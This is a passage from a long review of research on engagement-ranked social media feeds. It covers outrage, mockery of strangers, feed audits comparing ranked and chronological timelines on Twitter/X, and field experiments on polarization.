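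Posts with moral and emotional language are probably shared somewhat more, though how much more varies a lot between topics. What a post is about seems to matter more. In Rathje and colleagues' data, a moral-emotional word was associated with 10% more shares, compared with 67% for a word about the out-group. This gives some support to the claim that feeds promote posts showing people as foolish, since such posts always have a target but may contain no moral vocabulary.

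### Quoting to mock and quoting to agree

A quote post adds the user's own comment to someone else's post, which makes it the obvious tool for ridiculing a stranger. *Cross-platform impact of social media algorithmic adjustments on public discourse* (2024) reports that Twitter introduced the feature in 2015 after users asked for a way to express more critical views of a tweet. It also reports that users who quoted Joe Biden or Elon Musk almost never retweeted the same man. *The Systemic Impact of Deplatforming on Social Media* (2023) found a similar division among a group of far-right users, who mostly retweeted Republican politicians and quoted Democratic ones.

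Many quotes are friendly, though. *Carthago Delenda Est* (2024), a paper on modelling influence operations, cites a collection of labelled tweets in which 46.8% of quotes opposed the quoted post and 43.5% supported it. A ranking model that counted every quote as approval would be wrong about half the time. *Quote RTs on Twitter* (2016) looked at political quotes soon after the feature appeared and found that most neither agreed nor disagreed with the original tweet. The people who labelled those tweets often judged them differently, so the exact proportions are unreliable.

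Replies are more hostile. In the collection that *Carthago Delenda Est* cites, 44.0% of replies opposed the original post and 22.9% supported it. A formula that rewards replies will therefore often reward confrontation. *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats* (Bonk, 2026) reports a study that found X's ranking favoured rage bait.

People can oppose a post without mocking its author. *I Won the Election!* (2021) comes closer to measuring mockery, because the researchers read a small sample of tweets that quoted posts with a Twitter warning label. Some users parodied Trump's claim that he had won the 2020 election, announcing absurd victories of their own, such as a Nobel Prize. Four called the quoted author a liar, four called the author a loser, and six called the content disgraceful. Another 19 debunked a false claim and six reinforced one,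 so correction was at least as common as insult in this sample. But Twitter had marked all the quoted posts as doubtful, so they would attract more correction and ridicule than ordinary posts.

*Most users do not follow political elites on Twitter* (Wojcieszak, Casas and colleagues, 2022) is the largest study of how people share the other side's posts, covering a random sample of 1.5 million users between 2016 and 2019. About 60% followed no politicians, pundits or news organisations. The rest shared posts from their own side 13 times as often as posts from the other side, and they often added a negative comment to the latter.

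This is compatible with Rathje and colleagues' finding that posts about the out-group spread best, because people readily share what their own side writes about its opponents but rarely share what the opponents write themselves, except to criticise it. Someone who follows mainly one side would therefore see the other side mostly through unfriendly descriptions and quotes shared to criticise it. Those posts could make opponents look foolish even if the opponents seldom wrote anything foolish.

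### Why people react

People might react to a foolish post because it angers them, amuses them or makes them feel superior, or because they want to correct it or show loyalty to their own side. Researchers have measured some of these motives much better than others.

Researchers have studied anger more than other reactions, but mostly through what people write or which button they press. Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues note in *How social learning amplifies moral outrage expression in online social networks* that they measured only expressions of outrage, and that social media may separate these from the feeling. A user could write furious tweets all day without being especially upset. There is less evidence on amusement, and it comes mainly from use of the "haha" button and small samples of parody. The 19 debunking tweets show that people correct each other, but someone who corrects a stranger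 in public may also enjoy it.

Loyalty is easier to test experimentally. Brady and Van Bavel (2025), in *Social identity shapes antecedents and functional outcomes of moral emotion expression*, found that people who share moral-emotional messages seem more committed to their own party, but also less open-minded and less worth talking to across party lines. Sharing such a message can therefore improve a person's standing with allies. It is less certain that people share for that reason, because briefly reminding participants of their political identity produced only mixed evidence that they shared more.

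An older study of petitions also fits the idea that people want credit for taking a stand. *Digital Social Norm Enforcement* (Rost, Stahel and Frey, 2016) analysed 532,197 comments on 1,612 online petitions and found that people who gave their names were more aggressive than anonymous commenters. If people were mainly ashamed of their aggression, the anonymous comments should have been more aggressive. But people who care more about an issue may be both angrier and more willing to give their names.

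The feeling of superiority may be the motive most specific to foolishness, but it has the least evidence. *WTF?! Covid-19, indignation, and the internet* argues that expressing indignation shows an audience the speaker's values, which helps people form bonds but can also come across as self-aggrandising. This argument is philosophical, and the engagement studies above did not measure whether a stranger's stupid post makes readers feel clever.

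A ranking model can't distinguish these motives, but they could affect what users come to believe. Someone who laughs at a person as an oddity may not see that person as typical, while someone who is angry at the person may already see them as one of many.

### How likes change what people post

Reactions may also affect what people post. Users can see which posts do well, so if ridicule and outrage bring more likes, some may start posting more of both.

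Brady, McLoughlin and colleagues (2021) tested this with outrage. They trained a classifier on 26,000 tweets from controversies such as Brett Kavanaugh's nomination to the US Supreme Court, then applied it to 12.7 million tweets by 7,331 users. Half the sample came from people who had tweeted about Kavanaugh, and half from a less political group who had tweeted about a passenger United Airlines had forced off a plane.

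When a user's outraged tweets got twice the usual likes and shares, they expressed 2–3% more outrage the next day they tweeted. For someone who writes 20 outraged tweets a day, that is about half a tweet more. The effect was smaller for people who had been on Twitter longer, perhaps because they had already learned what their followers liked. Among the less political users, likes and shares for negative tweets in general had no such effect, so the learning seems fairly specific to outrage.

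These data can't prove that the likes caused the outrage. A two-day scandal could produce popular tweets on the first day and angry ones on the second, although the result held when the researchers controlled for events on particular days. They therefore ran two experiments, each with 120 people, on an imitation of Twitter. Participants scrolled through 12 tweets from a new network, then chose 30 times between posting an outraged tweet and a neutral one, aiming to get as many likes as possible.

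In the first experiment, outraged tweets earned more likes on average, and participants gradually chose them more often. In the second, some participants earned more likes for neutral tweets and learned to post those instead. Participants were told to maximise likes, which made learning almost inevitable, so the experiments show that people can follow such rewards, but not how much they care about them in ordinary life. The second experiment still suggests that outrage isn't uniquely easy to teach, and that a site where calm posts earned more likes might get more of them.

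People also copied what they saw. Participants whose 12 sample tweets were mostly outraged usually started with an outraged tweet, before they had received any likes. On the real Twitter, users in politically extreme networks expressed more outrage than their own politics would predict, and likes affected them less. This may be partly because angry people choose to follow extreme accounts. But if copying matters as well, a feed with more outrage could lead people to express more outrage even when nobody rewards them for it.

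Ceylan and Wood (2026) argue in *From likes to trusts* that, at a later stage of this process, repeated likes for attention-grabbing material can turn sharing it into a habit, even when the material is inaccurate. They propose adding a way to reward trustworthiness, and report that this can reduce misinformation without reducing engagement. However, their evidence concerns accuracy, and users might still mark a genuine video of a foolish person as trustworthy because it is accurate.

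The communication researcher David Clementson extends the argument from individual users to the whole site in *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe* (2026). He describes engagement ranking as a selection environment. Ranking rewards some messages and shows users which ones spread, so the messages available to everyone gradually change. This could happen even if no one learned what spreads. If accounts that mock others gain followers while people with duller accounts get discouraged and stop posting, mockery becomes a larger share of posts even though each remaining user posts exactly as before.

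The article is a commentary on misinformation, so it offers only a hypothesis about posts that show people as foolish, without measuring anything about them. If the hypothesis is right, comparing a ranked feed with a chronological one would underestimate the total effect of ranking, because both feeds would contain posts by people who had spent years learning what does well in a ranked feed. An experiment that gives a few thousand people a chronological feed for some weeks has the same weakness, because everyone they follow is still writing for the ranked feed.

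### Foolishness reposted, paid for and invented

Some accounts specialise in finding other people's worst moments, a practice older than today's ranked feeds. In 2006 Kevin Drum, then a blogger at Washington Monthly, popularised the word "nutpicking" for searching an opponent's comment section for the craziest remark and presenting it as typical.

The account Libs of TikTok does something similar with video, reposting clips by left-wing and LGBT TikTok users for a conservative audience, usually with a short caption. When Taylor Lorenz profiled it in the Washington Post in April 2022, it had more than 600,000 Twitter followers and had become a source for conservative media. Many people in the clips had made them sincerely for their own followers, much as Daisey Beaton had written about her garden. On the left, Right Wing Watch, a project of the liberal group People For the American Way, publishes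 clips of conservative preachers and broadcasters, although many of these are public figures with large audiences.

An account like this never has to invent anything. If it posts ten videos a day, it needs 3,650 a year. TikTok said in 2023 that it had 150 million users in the United States, so the account would have enough material if one in 41,000 of them posted one embarrassing video a year. Its followers could see a different person in every video and still learn almost nothing about the rest of TikTok's users.

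Payment gives people a reason to make themselves look foolish. In July 2023 X began sharing advertising revenue with popular users, based at first on the adverts among the replies to their posts, so a furious reply could earn the poster as much as an admiring one. In late 2024 X switched to paying for engagement from its paying subscribers, which can still come from people who dislike the post.

Winta Zesu, who makes videos in New York, told the BBC in 2024 that she had earned $150,000 from her posts the year before. She plays a model whose main problem is being too pretty, and she attributed the success of all her most popular videos to hateful comments. Many commenters apparently don't realise that she is playing a character, and they may think less of young women or influencers as a result.

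People can also use AI to make videos of foolish people who don't exist. In late 2025, Fox News Digital mistook some fake videos of food-stamp recipients for real ones and claimed in its first headline that recipients were threatening to ransack stores, TheWrap reported.

A nutpicker, who presents a group's most foolish members as typical, has to find real people, and a performer can play only so many parts. Someone with a video generator can make a video of a new fictional welfare recipient every few minutes, choosing each one's race, accent and opinions to match what viewers already suspect. A viewer who would dismiss one rude stranger as an exception may be persuaded by ten who seem unrelated, even if one person made all the videos in an afternoon.

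The three cases don't show how common such posts are. Journalists wrote about these cases because they had attracted attention, so treating them as typical of social media would be another instance of selection neglect.

### How exposure distorts engagement records

A more basic problem with the studies of shares and retweets is that people can react only to posts they see. Suppose users share 2% of the posts that reach them, whether or not those posts make someone look foolish. If the ranking shows each foolish post to 20,000 people and each ordinary post to 10,000, the foolish posts will get 400 shares each and the ordinary ones 200. A researcher with only the share counts would conclude that people are twice as likely to share foolish posts, although they are equally likely to share either kind.

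Most of Rathje and colleagues' data come from a period when Facebook and Twitter ranked their feeds, and the researchers say they can't tell how much the algorithms contributed. Ranking is unlikely to explain the whole pattern, since a model trained on reactions wouldn't have ranked posts about the out-group higher unless people had reacted to similar ones. But ranking could easily have turned a modest preference for these posts into a large difference in shares.

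Dividing shares by the number of people who saw each post would only partly correct for the effect of ranking, because ranking also selects who sees each post based on how likely they are to react. Suppose a feed shows an absurd left-wing post mainly to conservatives who love to mock the left, and a gardening post to a wide mix of people. The absurd post will get more replies per view, even if a random group of users would have found the gardening post more interesting. To separate a post's appeal from the effect of who was shown it, a researcher would have to show the posts to people regardless of how likely they were to react.

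Engagement records also count people in proportion to how often they react, so someone who quotes 50 posts a day appears 50 times and someone who only reads doesn't appear at all. A small minority of users writes most of the harmful content. If the people who reward it are also a minority, the high counts may come from a few enthusiasts while most readers scroll past.

The cases don't isolate the effect of ranking either. Libs of TikTok's followers chose to see its posts, and retweets and sympathetic broadcasters could spread them further. Fox's story gave the food-stamp videos an audience outside social media. X's payments reward replies directly, so they would encourage some rage bait even if every feed were chronological.

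## Audits that compare ranked feeds with unranked ones

The number of likes and shares a post gets depends on both how appealing it is and how many people the feed showed it to. Audits avoid this problem by recording which posts the feed shows. Researchers collect the posts at the top of a user's ranked feed, find out what the same user would have seen at that moment without ranking, and compare the two sets. The user follows the same accounts in both cases, so a preference for following angry people can't by itself explain the difference.

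Some auditors set up artificial accounts and read the feeds those accounts receive, as an early study of Twitter did with eight accounts. Recruiting real users costs more, but their feeds reflect real habits, and researchers can ask them what they think of each post.

### Ten ranked tweets against the ten newest

Smitha Milli and five colleagues audited Twitter over two weeks in February 2023 and published the final version of their study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, in 2025. They recruited 806 American adults through a website that pays people for online tasks. Participants had to use Twitter at least a few times a week and follow at least 50 accounts. Each installed a browser extension that covered the page while it copied the first ten tweets in their ranked feed, so they couldn't read the tweets yet. At the same time, the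 researchers fetched the ten newest tweets from the accounts that person followed. They left out adverts and private tweets. On average, 2.35 of the ten tweets were the same in both sets.

The researchers then paid participants $10 to spend about half an hour answering questions about all the tweets, which appeared in random order. For each tweet, participants said how angry, sad, anxious and happy the author seemed, and how the tweet made them feel. If a tweet was political, they also said whether its author expressed hostility to the other side, and whether the tweet made them feel better or worse about people on the left and the right. People could take part up to four times. After dropping anyone who failed an attention check, the researchers had 1,730 sets of answers.

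The table gives the averages for some of the questions. The last column shows each difference in standard deviations, which here measure how much participants' averages varied in the chronological feed.

| Question | Chronological feed | Ranked feed | Difference (SD) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Author's anger (0 to 4) | 0.35 | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| Reader's anger (0 to 4) | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.27 |
| Tweets hostile to an out-group | 8.5% | 11.6% | 0.24 |
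| Reader's feelings about the out-group (−2 to 2) | −0.11 | −0.15 | −0.17 |

The ranked tweets were angrier and more hostile than the unranked ones, and they left readers feeling slightly worse about the other side and slightly better about their own. Among political tweets, the anger expressed was 0.75 standard deviations higher in the ranked feed. The two feeds contained about the same amount of political content, so the ranking mainly changed which political tweets people saw.

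The effect looks smaller in raw numbers than in standard deviations. The ranked feed had about one extra hostile tweet in every 32, or roughly one per session, since people typically read 30 tweets in a session according to another audit that Milli and colleagues cite. If 8.5% of tweets are hostile without ranking and 11.6% with it, ranking made a hostile tweet about 1.4 times as likely to appear as any other tweet. The earlier illustrations of how ranking could fill a feed with egregious posts used factors of five and ten. Twitter may have favoured the very worst tweets by a factor of more than 1.4, but a yes-or-no question about hostility can't measure that.

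The chronological feed also made people feel worse about the out-group, and its effect was nearly three quarters as large as the ranked feed's. Most of the ranked feed's effect therefore came from the accounts people had chosen to follow, and ranking made it larger.

The share of political tweets that came from the out-group rose from 11% in the chronological feed to 16% in the ranked one, while the share from the user's own side barely changed. Users' worse feelings toward the out-group may therefore come partly from reading its tweets and partly from reading their own side's attacks on it.

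Readers can misjudge how angry a stranger is, so Milli and colleagues also asked the language model GPT-4 the same questions about the tweets and found a similar pattern. The sample is a bigger concern, because 77% of participants were Democrats or leaned that way, and more than half were under 35. However, the rise in hostile tweets and the worse feelings about the out-group appeared among both left-leaning and right-leaning users.

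Participants answered straight after reading each tweet, and their feelings may have faded within the hour. To test whether the effects last, researchers have to assign people to a feed for weeks, as *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) did. The audit's results also date from early 2023, and X has since replaced the system that produced them with the Grok-based one. The new system may well have a similar bias, but that bias could be much larger or smaller.

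### What people said they wanted to see

To check whether users want the hostile tweets in their feeds, Milli and colleagues asked participants, for every tweet, whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter. They scored "no" as −1, "indifferent" as 0 and "yes" as 1. Overall, ranked tweets scored very slightly higher than chronological ones, at 0.53 against 0.51, but ranked political tweets scored lower than chronological political tweets, at 0.47 against 0.52.

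Twitter's own experiments had found that people spent more time on the site with the ranked feed. However, the ranking chose political tweets that participants valued a little less than those in the unranked feed. Their average rating of these tweets was still about halfway between "indifferent" and "yes", so they leaned towards wanting to see them. Participants may also have been embarrassed to say that they enjoy a nasty argument, which is the kind of reason economists often trust what people do over what they say.

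The researchers then tested a feed ranked by these answers. They kept the ten tweets each person most wanted to see out of the 18 or so different ones that person had rated, breaking ties at random. The new feed contained less anger and partisanship, and fewer hostile tweets, than Twitter's ranked feed.

Most of this improvement came from showing readers less of the other side. The new feed had fewer tweets by the out-group and fewer attacks on the reader's own side, but attacks on the out-group stayed about as common. Readers also didn't feel significantly better about the out-group after seeing the new feed's tweets than after seeing those chosen by Twitter's ranking. A feed based on what people say they want might therefore protect them from insults while still showing them their opponents at their worst. In one respect it would be a worse guide to what those opponents are like, because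 readers would see fewer of the opponents' own posts.

The trial's choice of tweets was limited because Twitter's ranking had picked about half of those available. A larger pool might have included polite tweets from the other side that people would have been happy to read. When the researchers broke ties in favour of tweets without hostility, hostile tweets became much less common and the feed didn't tilt further towards the reader's own side. With only three possible answers, there must have been many ties, so a small change to the tie-breaking rule could replace a lot of tweets.

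Asking about one tweet at a time may also miss part of what people want. *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) found that young adults distinguished posts that attract engagement from those an ideal feed should put first. They also considered the feed as a whole, including its balance of perspectives. Someone might say they want to see each of ten posts mocking the other party and still not want a feed made up of them.

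### Posts that clash with users' values

In *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025), participants chose the values they wanted their feed to reflect, and the researchers reordered the tweets to match. The new order had no correlation with the engagement ranking. This suggests that the engagement ranking neither favored nor disfavored tweets that reflected people's chosen values.

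Some of the same researchers later found a stronger result in the audit of X users' values mentioned near the start. Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026), in *Value misalignment in X’s feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, studied 715 American X users in September and October 2024, recruited to match the country on ethnicity, gender and party. A browser extension collected each participant's two feeds, and a language model rated how strongly each post expressed each of the 19 values.

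The researchers measured amplification only among posts by accounts the user followed, and asked which values made such a post more likely to reach the "For You" feed. This keeps strangers' posts from affecting the comparison, but those posts are a large part of what people complain about on X.

They then compared each person's ranking of the 19 values with two other rankings, using a correlation that is 1 when two orders are identical, −1 when one is the reverse of the other, and 0 when they are unrelated. For the posts by followed accounts, the average correlation was 0.30, so people tend to follow accounts that share their values. For the values that X amplified, it was −0.15, which means that even among accounts users had chosen to follow, X's amplification modestly favored values they ranked lower.

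The correlation between what X amplified and what users valued was −0.23 for Democrats and −0.04 for Republicans. When Epstein and colleagues repeated the study, it was about −0.20 for Democrats and 0.04 for Republicans, so the claim that X promotes posts against people's values is well supported for Democrats but doubtful for Republicans. Both groups overestimated how well X matched their values, thinking that it amplified posts somewhat in line with them.

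X amplified posts about following rules, keeping society secure and respecting tradition, and demoted posts about caring for others, being dependable and protecting nature. None of these themes is about making people look foolish, although a post that scolds a stranger for bad behaviour might well score high on following rules.

### How replies might explain it

To find out why this happens, the researchers recorded what participants did over the next 24 hours. The table shows how well the values in the posts matched the users' own.

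| | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |
| Values X amplified | −0.23 | −0.04 |

People liked and reposted posts that matched their values, but replied to a much more mixed set. Epstein and colleagues suggest that this creates a loop in which a user argues with a post, X's model treats the reply as a sign of interest and shows the user more posts like it, and the user argues with those too.

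The loop is an inference, and the researchers say it still needs an experimental test. The evidence on replies is also thin, because only about 65 (6.8%) of the 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people were replies. Dividing these between two parties and 19 values leaves few for each.

Although replies are rare, they could still matter a great deal if X gives them enough weight. In Twitter's 2023 documentation, a reply counts 27 times as much as a like. At that weight, replies would supply about two thirds of the average score, assuming that all other interactions are likes and that X predicts each at its actual rate. At the August 2026 weight of ten likes per reply, they would supply about 42%. The study took place between those dates, and X may have been using other weights at the time.

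Another possible explanation is that X promotes whatever is popular across the whole platform. The posts that got the most likes, reposts and replies overall expressed values closer to those of Republicans, so promoting them would show Democrats more posts that clashed with their values, even if they never replied to anything. This explanation and the personal loop could both be true. If the loop is the cause, a Democrat who stopped arguing would gradually get a more agreeable feed, but if general popularity is the cause, that person's feed would hardly change.

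The team was less careful when writing for the public. In an article published by Stuff, they called the weight on replies "the smoking gun", but the paper says only that such a loop is possible. Stanford HAI wrote that users are more likely to engage with posts they disagree with, but likes and reposts made up over 90% of the interactions and tended to go to posts that matched people's values. Headlines, including the one on Bonk's article, described the finding as about rage bait, but the researchers measured values and didn't ask whether anyone had written a post to provoke.

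In an interview reported in 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Epstein didn't want to speculate about why the effect was stronger for Democrats. He did mention that X might have more right-wing posts overall, or that Democrats might respond differently to posts they dislike.

### What X's former head of product said

Nikita Bier, who had recently been X's head of product, responded to the study on 18 August 2026. Bier wrote that the model's predictions of replies had been the biggest cause of rage bait in people's feeds, and that X had known that "angry replies were causing people to see more of that content". Bier said this changed in July, when X gave predicted replies a "15x boost" for posts by friends, and that the boost had cut rage bait by an order of magnitude.

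Bier's admission is valuable because he could have seen data that outsiders can't, and he had little reason to invent a fault in X's product. It supports the idea that angry replies affect what people see afterwards. It doesn't show that this effect explains the clash of values in the 2024 study or the difference between the parties.

The claim of a tenfold improvement is weaker. Bier gave no figures, and didn't say what X counts as rage bait or how long it tracked the results. An executive also has an obvious reason to say a problem has gone away. Bonk's feed still seemed to be full of rage bait, though one person's feed is not much evidence either.

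X did make a change of this kind, which Bier had announced on 13 July as a "small tweak" to show people more posts from accounts that they follow and that follow them back. Social Media Today quotes him as saying that X had noticed this information was missing from its algorithm. Engadget's *X's algorithm will finally prioritize replies from people you already follow* (2026) also quotes his complaint that replies had come to feel like a "battleground with people you don't recognize". Bier doesn't mention rage bait in either quotation.

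The published code also suggests a smaller boost than Bier described. According to *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, the August version adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 when two users follow each other. The new weight of 20 is four times the old one, so "15x" may be a loose description of the added 15. The boost applies only to original posts, and it helps a friend's post only to the extent that the user seems likely to reply.

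The change gives friends' posts more points without taking any away from strangers' rage bait. In the earlier example, the absurd post scored 0.105 under the August weights. Before the change, a friend's post with a 5% chance of a like needed a 1.6% chance of a reply to match that score. Now it needs 0.4%. Many ordinary posts could reach that level, so a user with hundreds of talkative friends might see far less rage bait, though someone with no mutual followers would see no difference.

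If Bier is right, an audit of X today would find less hostility than one from 2024. X could settle this by publishing its measurements, or outside researchers could repeat either audit.

### Facebook, YouTube and TikTok

Results from other platforms don't all agree with those from Twitter. Milli and colleagues discuss a Facebook study by Agan and others, which found that engagement ranking showed people more posts from their own racial or religious group, and that ranking by what people said they wanted reduced this. On Twitter, ranking by what people said they wanted increased the share of posts from their own political side. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own race or religion partly by reflex, but their own party on purpose. If so, asking users to think before choosing would reduce some kinds of bias but not others.

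Ranking also affected political posts differently on Facebook and Twitter. In 2023 Andrew Guess and others found that Facebook's ranking increased posts from both political sides, especially the user's own. Twitter's ranking mostly added posts from the other side. A feed dominated by allies can still make opponents look foolish, but it would do so through what the allies say about them.

Studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions or links on other sites, though many people had suspected that recommendations led viewers there step by step. Someone may therefore watch a lot of extreme videos even if the ranking doesn't favour those videos. The same is true of compilations of strangers embarrassing themselves, which many viewers may have searched for.

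TikTok is harder to audit in this way because followed accounts play a small part there, so a chronological feed of their videos would be one that few people use. The loop could also work differently, because TikTok's system was reported in 2021 to predict how long someone would watch a video, as well as whether they would like it or comment on it. If a user watches a stranger's humiliation to the end, TikTok may show them another such video even if they never write an angry reply.

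### What to compare the feed with

The chronological feed is a convenient baseline because some users can switch to it, but news organisations dominated it in the Twitter audit, probably because they post so often. The ranked feed had about half as many links and fewer verified authors, and more of its tweets came from accounts the user didn't follow.

An audit could make a ranking look biased towards hostility when it isn't, because accounts that post often fill more of a chronological feed. Suppose a user follows 100 accounts. One is a news agency that posts 60 calm headlines a day, and the other 99 post once a day each, including ten that always post something hostile. In a chronological feed, 10 of the day's 159 posts are hostile, or about 6%. If the ranking just picked one post per account, 10 out of 100 would be hostile. Hostile posts would be about 1.6 times as common in the ranked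 feed, although hostility played no part in the ranking.

That factor is larger than the real one of about 1.4, so part of what Milli and colleagues found could come from the ranked feed showing fewer posts by news organisations. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, because news organisations also post about politics, and hostility was more common even among political tweets alone, at 46% in the ranked feed against 38% in the chronological one. Researchers could check this by using a baseline that takes one recent post from each account.

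Other problems with the baseline lower the estimate. Ranking influences whom people follow as well as what they write. People tend to follow accounts they first saw in a ranked feed, so after a few years ranking has partly shaped the list of accounts they follow, but an audit treats that list as part of the unranked baseline.

Neither the ranked feed nor the unranked one is a fair sample of people. Suppose, purely as an illustration, that 2% of what people write is hostile to an out-group. Choosing whom to follow would then have raised the share to 8.5%, and ranking would have raised it to 11.6%, so most of the distortion would have come before ranking.

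None of the audits measured whether posts made people look foolish. Milli and colleagues asked whether the author was "expressing anger, frustration, or hostility" towards a person or group on the other side. An angry tweet about a tax bill would count even if it made nobody look stupid, though a cheerful joke about a stupid opponent might not. The researchers asked this only about political tweets, so the sneering at Beaton's coffee in the garden would have scored zero unless the person rating it thought it was about a political or social issue.

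Their method would suit the question well, though, because when a tweet quoted another one, participants rated both the original post and the comment on it. A new audit could also ask participants whether the tweet makes somebody look foolish, and whether that person is a politician, an opponent or an ordinary member of the public.

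## Field experiments that change what users see

Researchers test whether the hostile posts counted in audits change people's minds by randomly assigning people to different feeds and questioning them afterwards. Random assignment makes the groups similar, so later differences between them probably come from the feeds rather than from the kind of person who would choose each feed.

The main difficulty in these experiments is getting control of a feed. Condom-Tibau, Puccetti and colleagues (2026) compare the usual methods in *Open Platform Field Experiments* and find that each has a drawback. A company can let researchers alter its real ranking, but they then depend on the company. A browser extension can rearrange posts without anyone's permission, but it doesn't work in the phone apps that most people use. Some newer sites let outsiders build their own feeds, which gives researchers the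 most control, but the users are fewer and less typical. The experiments below include examples of all three methods, as well as one that pays people to change a setting.

### The 2020 test on Facebook and Instagram

*How do social media feed algorithms affect attitudes and behavior* (Guess, Malhotra and colleagues, 2023) reports an experiment run with Meta during the 2020 US election. For three months, some consenting Facebook and Instagram users saw a chronological feed, while others kept the ranked one. More than 20,000 people took part on each site.

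The chronological feed showed people more political posts and more posts from untrustworthy sources on both sites, but fewer posts with uncivil language on Facebook. People also spent much less time on both sites. Yet the researchers detected no change in affective polarization or in the other main political attitudes they measured.

Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?*, an interview with Guess, describes two companion experiments that also found no change in attitudes. One reduced posts from like-minded sources, and the other reduced reshared posts. The second result is some evidence against the claim about foolish posts, because many people come across a stranger's foolishness through resharing.

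After the election, Facebook made temporary emergency changes to its ranking to slow the spread of false claims about voter fraud. *Social media algorithms can curb misinformation, but do they?*, a later critique of the comparison, shows that these changes reduced misinformation in the control group, which had kept the ranked feed. Readers could therefore wrongly conclude that Facebook's ordinary ranking exposes people to less misinformation than a chronological feed does.

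The criticism is strong on that point, but it applies less to attitudes. If the emergency changes also made the ranked feed calmer than usual, the two groups saw more similar posts, and any effect on attitudes would have been harder to detect. But the changes came only after election day, when the groups had already spent several weeks with different feeds. The null result on polarization is probably sound for those three months but a poor guide to what Facebook's ranking does in ordinary times.

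A chronological feed also differs from a ranked one in many ways. Seeing fewer insults might have made people like the other party more, while seeing more political posts made them like it less, leaving no overall change. To measure the effect of hostile posts, researchers have to change only the number of hostile posts.

### Moving hostile posts up and down on X

*Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues, 2024; final version in *Science*, 2025) reports a field experiment on X in the summer of 2024. The researchers recruited 1,256 Democrats and Republicans whose feeds were at least 5% political. Each participant installed a browser extension that sent their "For You" feed to the researchers' server and reordered the posts within about three seconds.

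A language model checked every political post for eight attitudes, including contempt for the other party, support for political violence and opposition to working across party lines. A post that expressed at least four of them counted as hostile. Before the experiment changed the feeds, about a third of the posts people saw were political and about a third of those were hostile, so hostile posts made up 10.6% of the feed.

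Participants saw their ordinary feeds for three days, then changed feeds for seven. In one experiment, the extension pushed hostile posts far down the feed, and participants saw 91% fewer than a control group. In the other, it inserted extra hostile posts that agreed with the participant's own politics, and participants saw 23% more. The day after the feed changes ended, everyone rated from 0 to 100 how warmly they felt towards people in the other party.

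People who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 degrees warmer than their control group, and people who had seen more were 2.5 degrees colder. About three quarters of participants hadn't noticed any effect on their experience of X, so they were probably not just giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted.

Oddly, the smaller change to the feed had at least as large an effect. This could be chance, because the margin of error on each result runs from under 0.2 degrees to over 4. But the added posts also differed from the removed ones. They came from the reader's own side, and ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* describes them as more intense. A few vicious posts by allies may affect readers as much as a larger number of milder ones from all sides.

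The extension also put short questions in the feed. While scrolling, people shown fewer hostile posts reported about 5 points less anger on a 100-point scale, and those shown more reported about 5 points more. At the end of the study, the researchers found no difference in the emotions people remembered from the week. So the anger people report in audits right after reading a tweet seems to fade quickly, while a little of the coldness towards the other party lasts at least until the next day.

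The experiment took place during a few heated weeks that included the attempt on Trump's life and Biden's withdrawal from the race. Daniel Gayo Avello, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, points out that it excluded anyone who uses X only through the app. Piccardi and colleagues asked how people felt about the other party, but did not ask how many of its members they thought were like the ones in the posts.

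Their result allows a rough prediction about X's own ranking. The 2023 Twitter audit found about 36% more hostile tweets in the ranked feed than in the chronological one. The two studies define hostility differently, but if 23% more hostile posts cool people's feelings by 2.5 degrees in a week, switching from X's chronological feed to its ranked one should have a visible effect on affective polarization.

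### Switching X's ranking on and off

Gauthier and colleagues had made that switch a year earlier and did not find the effect. In the summer of 2023, they paid American X users to use either the ranked or the chronological feed for about seven weeks, and 4,965 people finished the study. Because 24% had been using the chronological feed beforehand, the researchers could test the effects of switching ranking on as well as off.

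Neither switch changed affective polarization, and the estimates were precise enough to rule out anything but a small effect. This result may differ from Piccardi and colleagues' partly because of how often participants used X. They could qualify by using it several times a month, whereas Piccardi and colleagues told theirs to use it every day. X's ranking also changed much more than the amount of hostility in the feed. Entertainment accounts supplied 42% of the posts in the chronological feed and 52% in the ranked one, while news organisations' share fell from 27% to 11%.

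Switching the ranking on did change some opinions. People moved from the chronological feed to the ranked one became more likely to prioritize issues such as inflation, immigration and crime. They were also 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable, and 7.4 points less likely to view the Ukrainian president Volodymyr Zelensky positively. On a combined measure of all such opinions, they moved 0.12 standard deviations in a conservative direction. Compared with the chronological feed, X's ranking showed people about 20% more conservative posts but only 3% more liberal ones.

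Switching the ranking off had no such effect. Gauthier and colleagues attribute this partly to the accounts people started following while using the ranked feed, which they still follow after the ranking is turned off. Participants who were moved to the ranked feed started following more conservative activists. The researchers calculated that a chronological feed for these participants would contain 60% more posts by conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched.

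This could also explain why the Meta test found no effect, since it only switched ranking off. The same may apply to posts that show others as foolish. Someone who discovers Libs of TikTok through a ranked feed and follows it will keep seeing its clips in a chronological one. The people who had chosen the chronological feed could also differ from other users, for example in how easily new material persuades them. Gauthier and colleagues adjusted for age, education and similar traits, but they couldn't adjust for personality.

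The opinions that changed were about policies and public figures. A user can come to worry more about crime without thinking any worse of their neighbours, so these results provide little evidence about whether feeds change beliefs about the typical person.

### Five other rankings over six months

A different ranking might reduce any harm that a ranked feed does. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative rankings, three of them chosen through a competition among researchers. A browser extension changed the feeds of desktop users on Facebook, X and Reddit from September 2024 to February 2025. The analysis covers 9,386 people, 2,729 of whom kept the platforms' own rankings.

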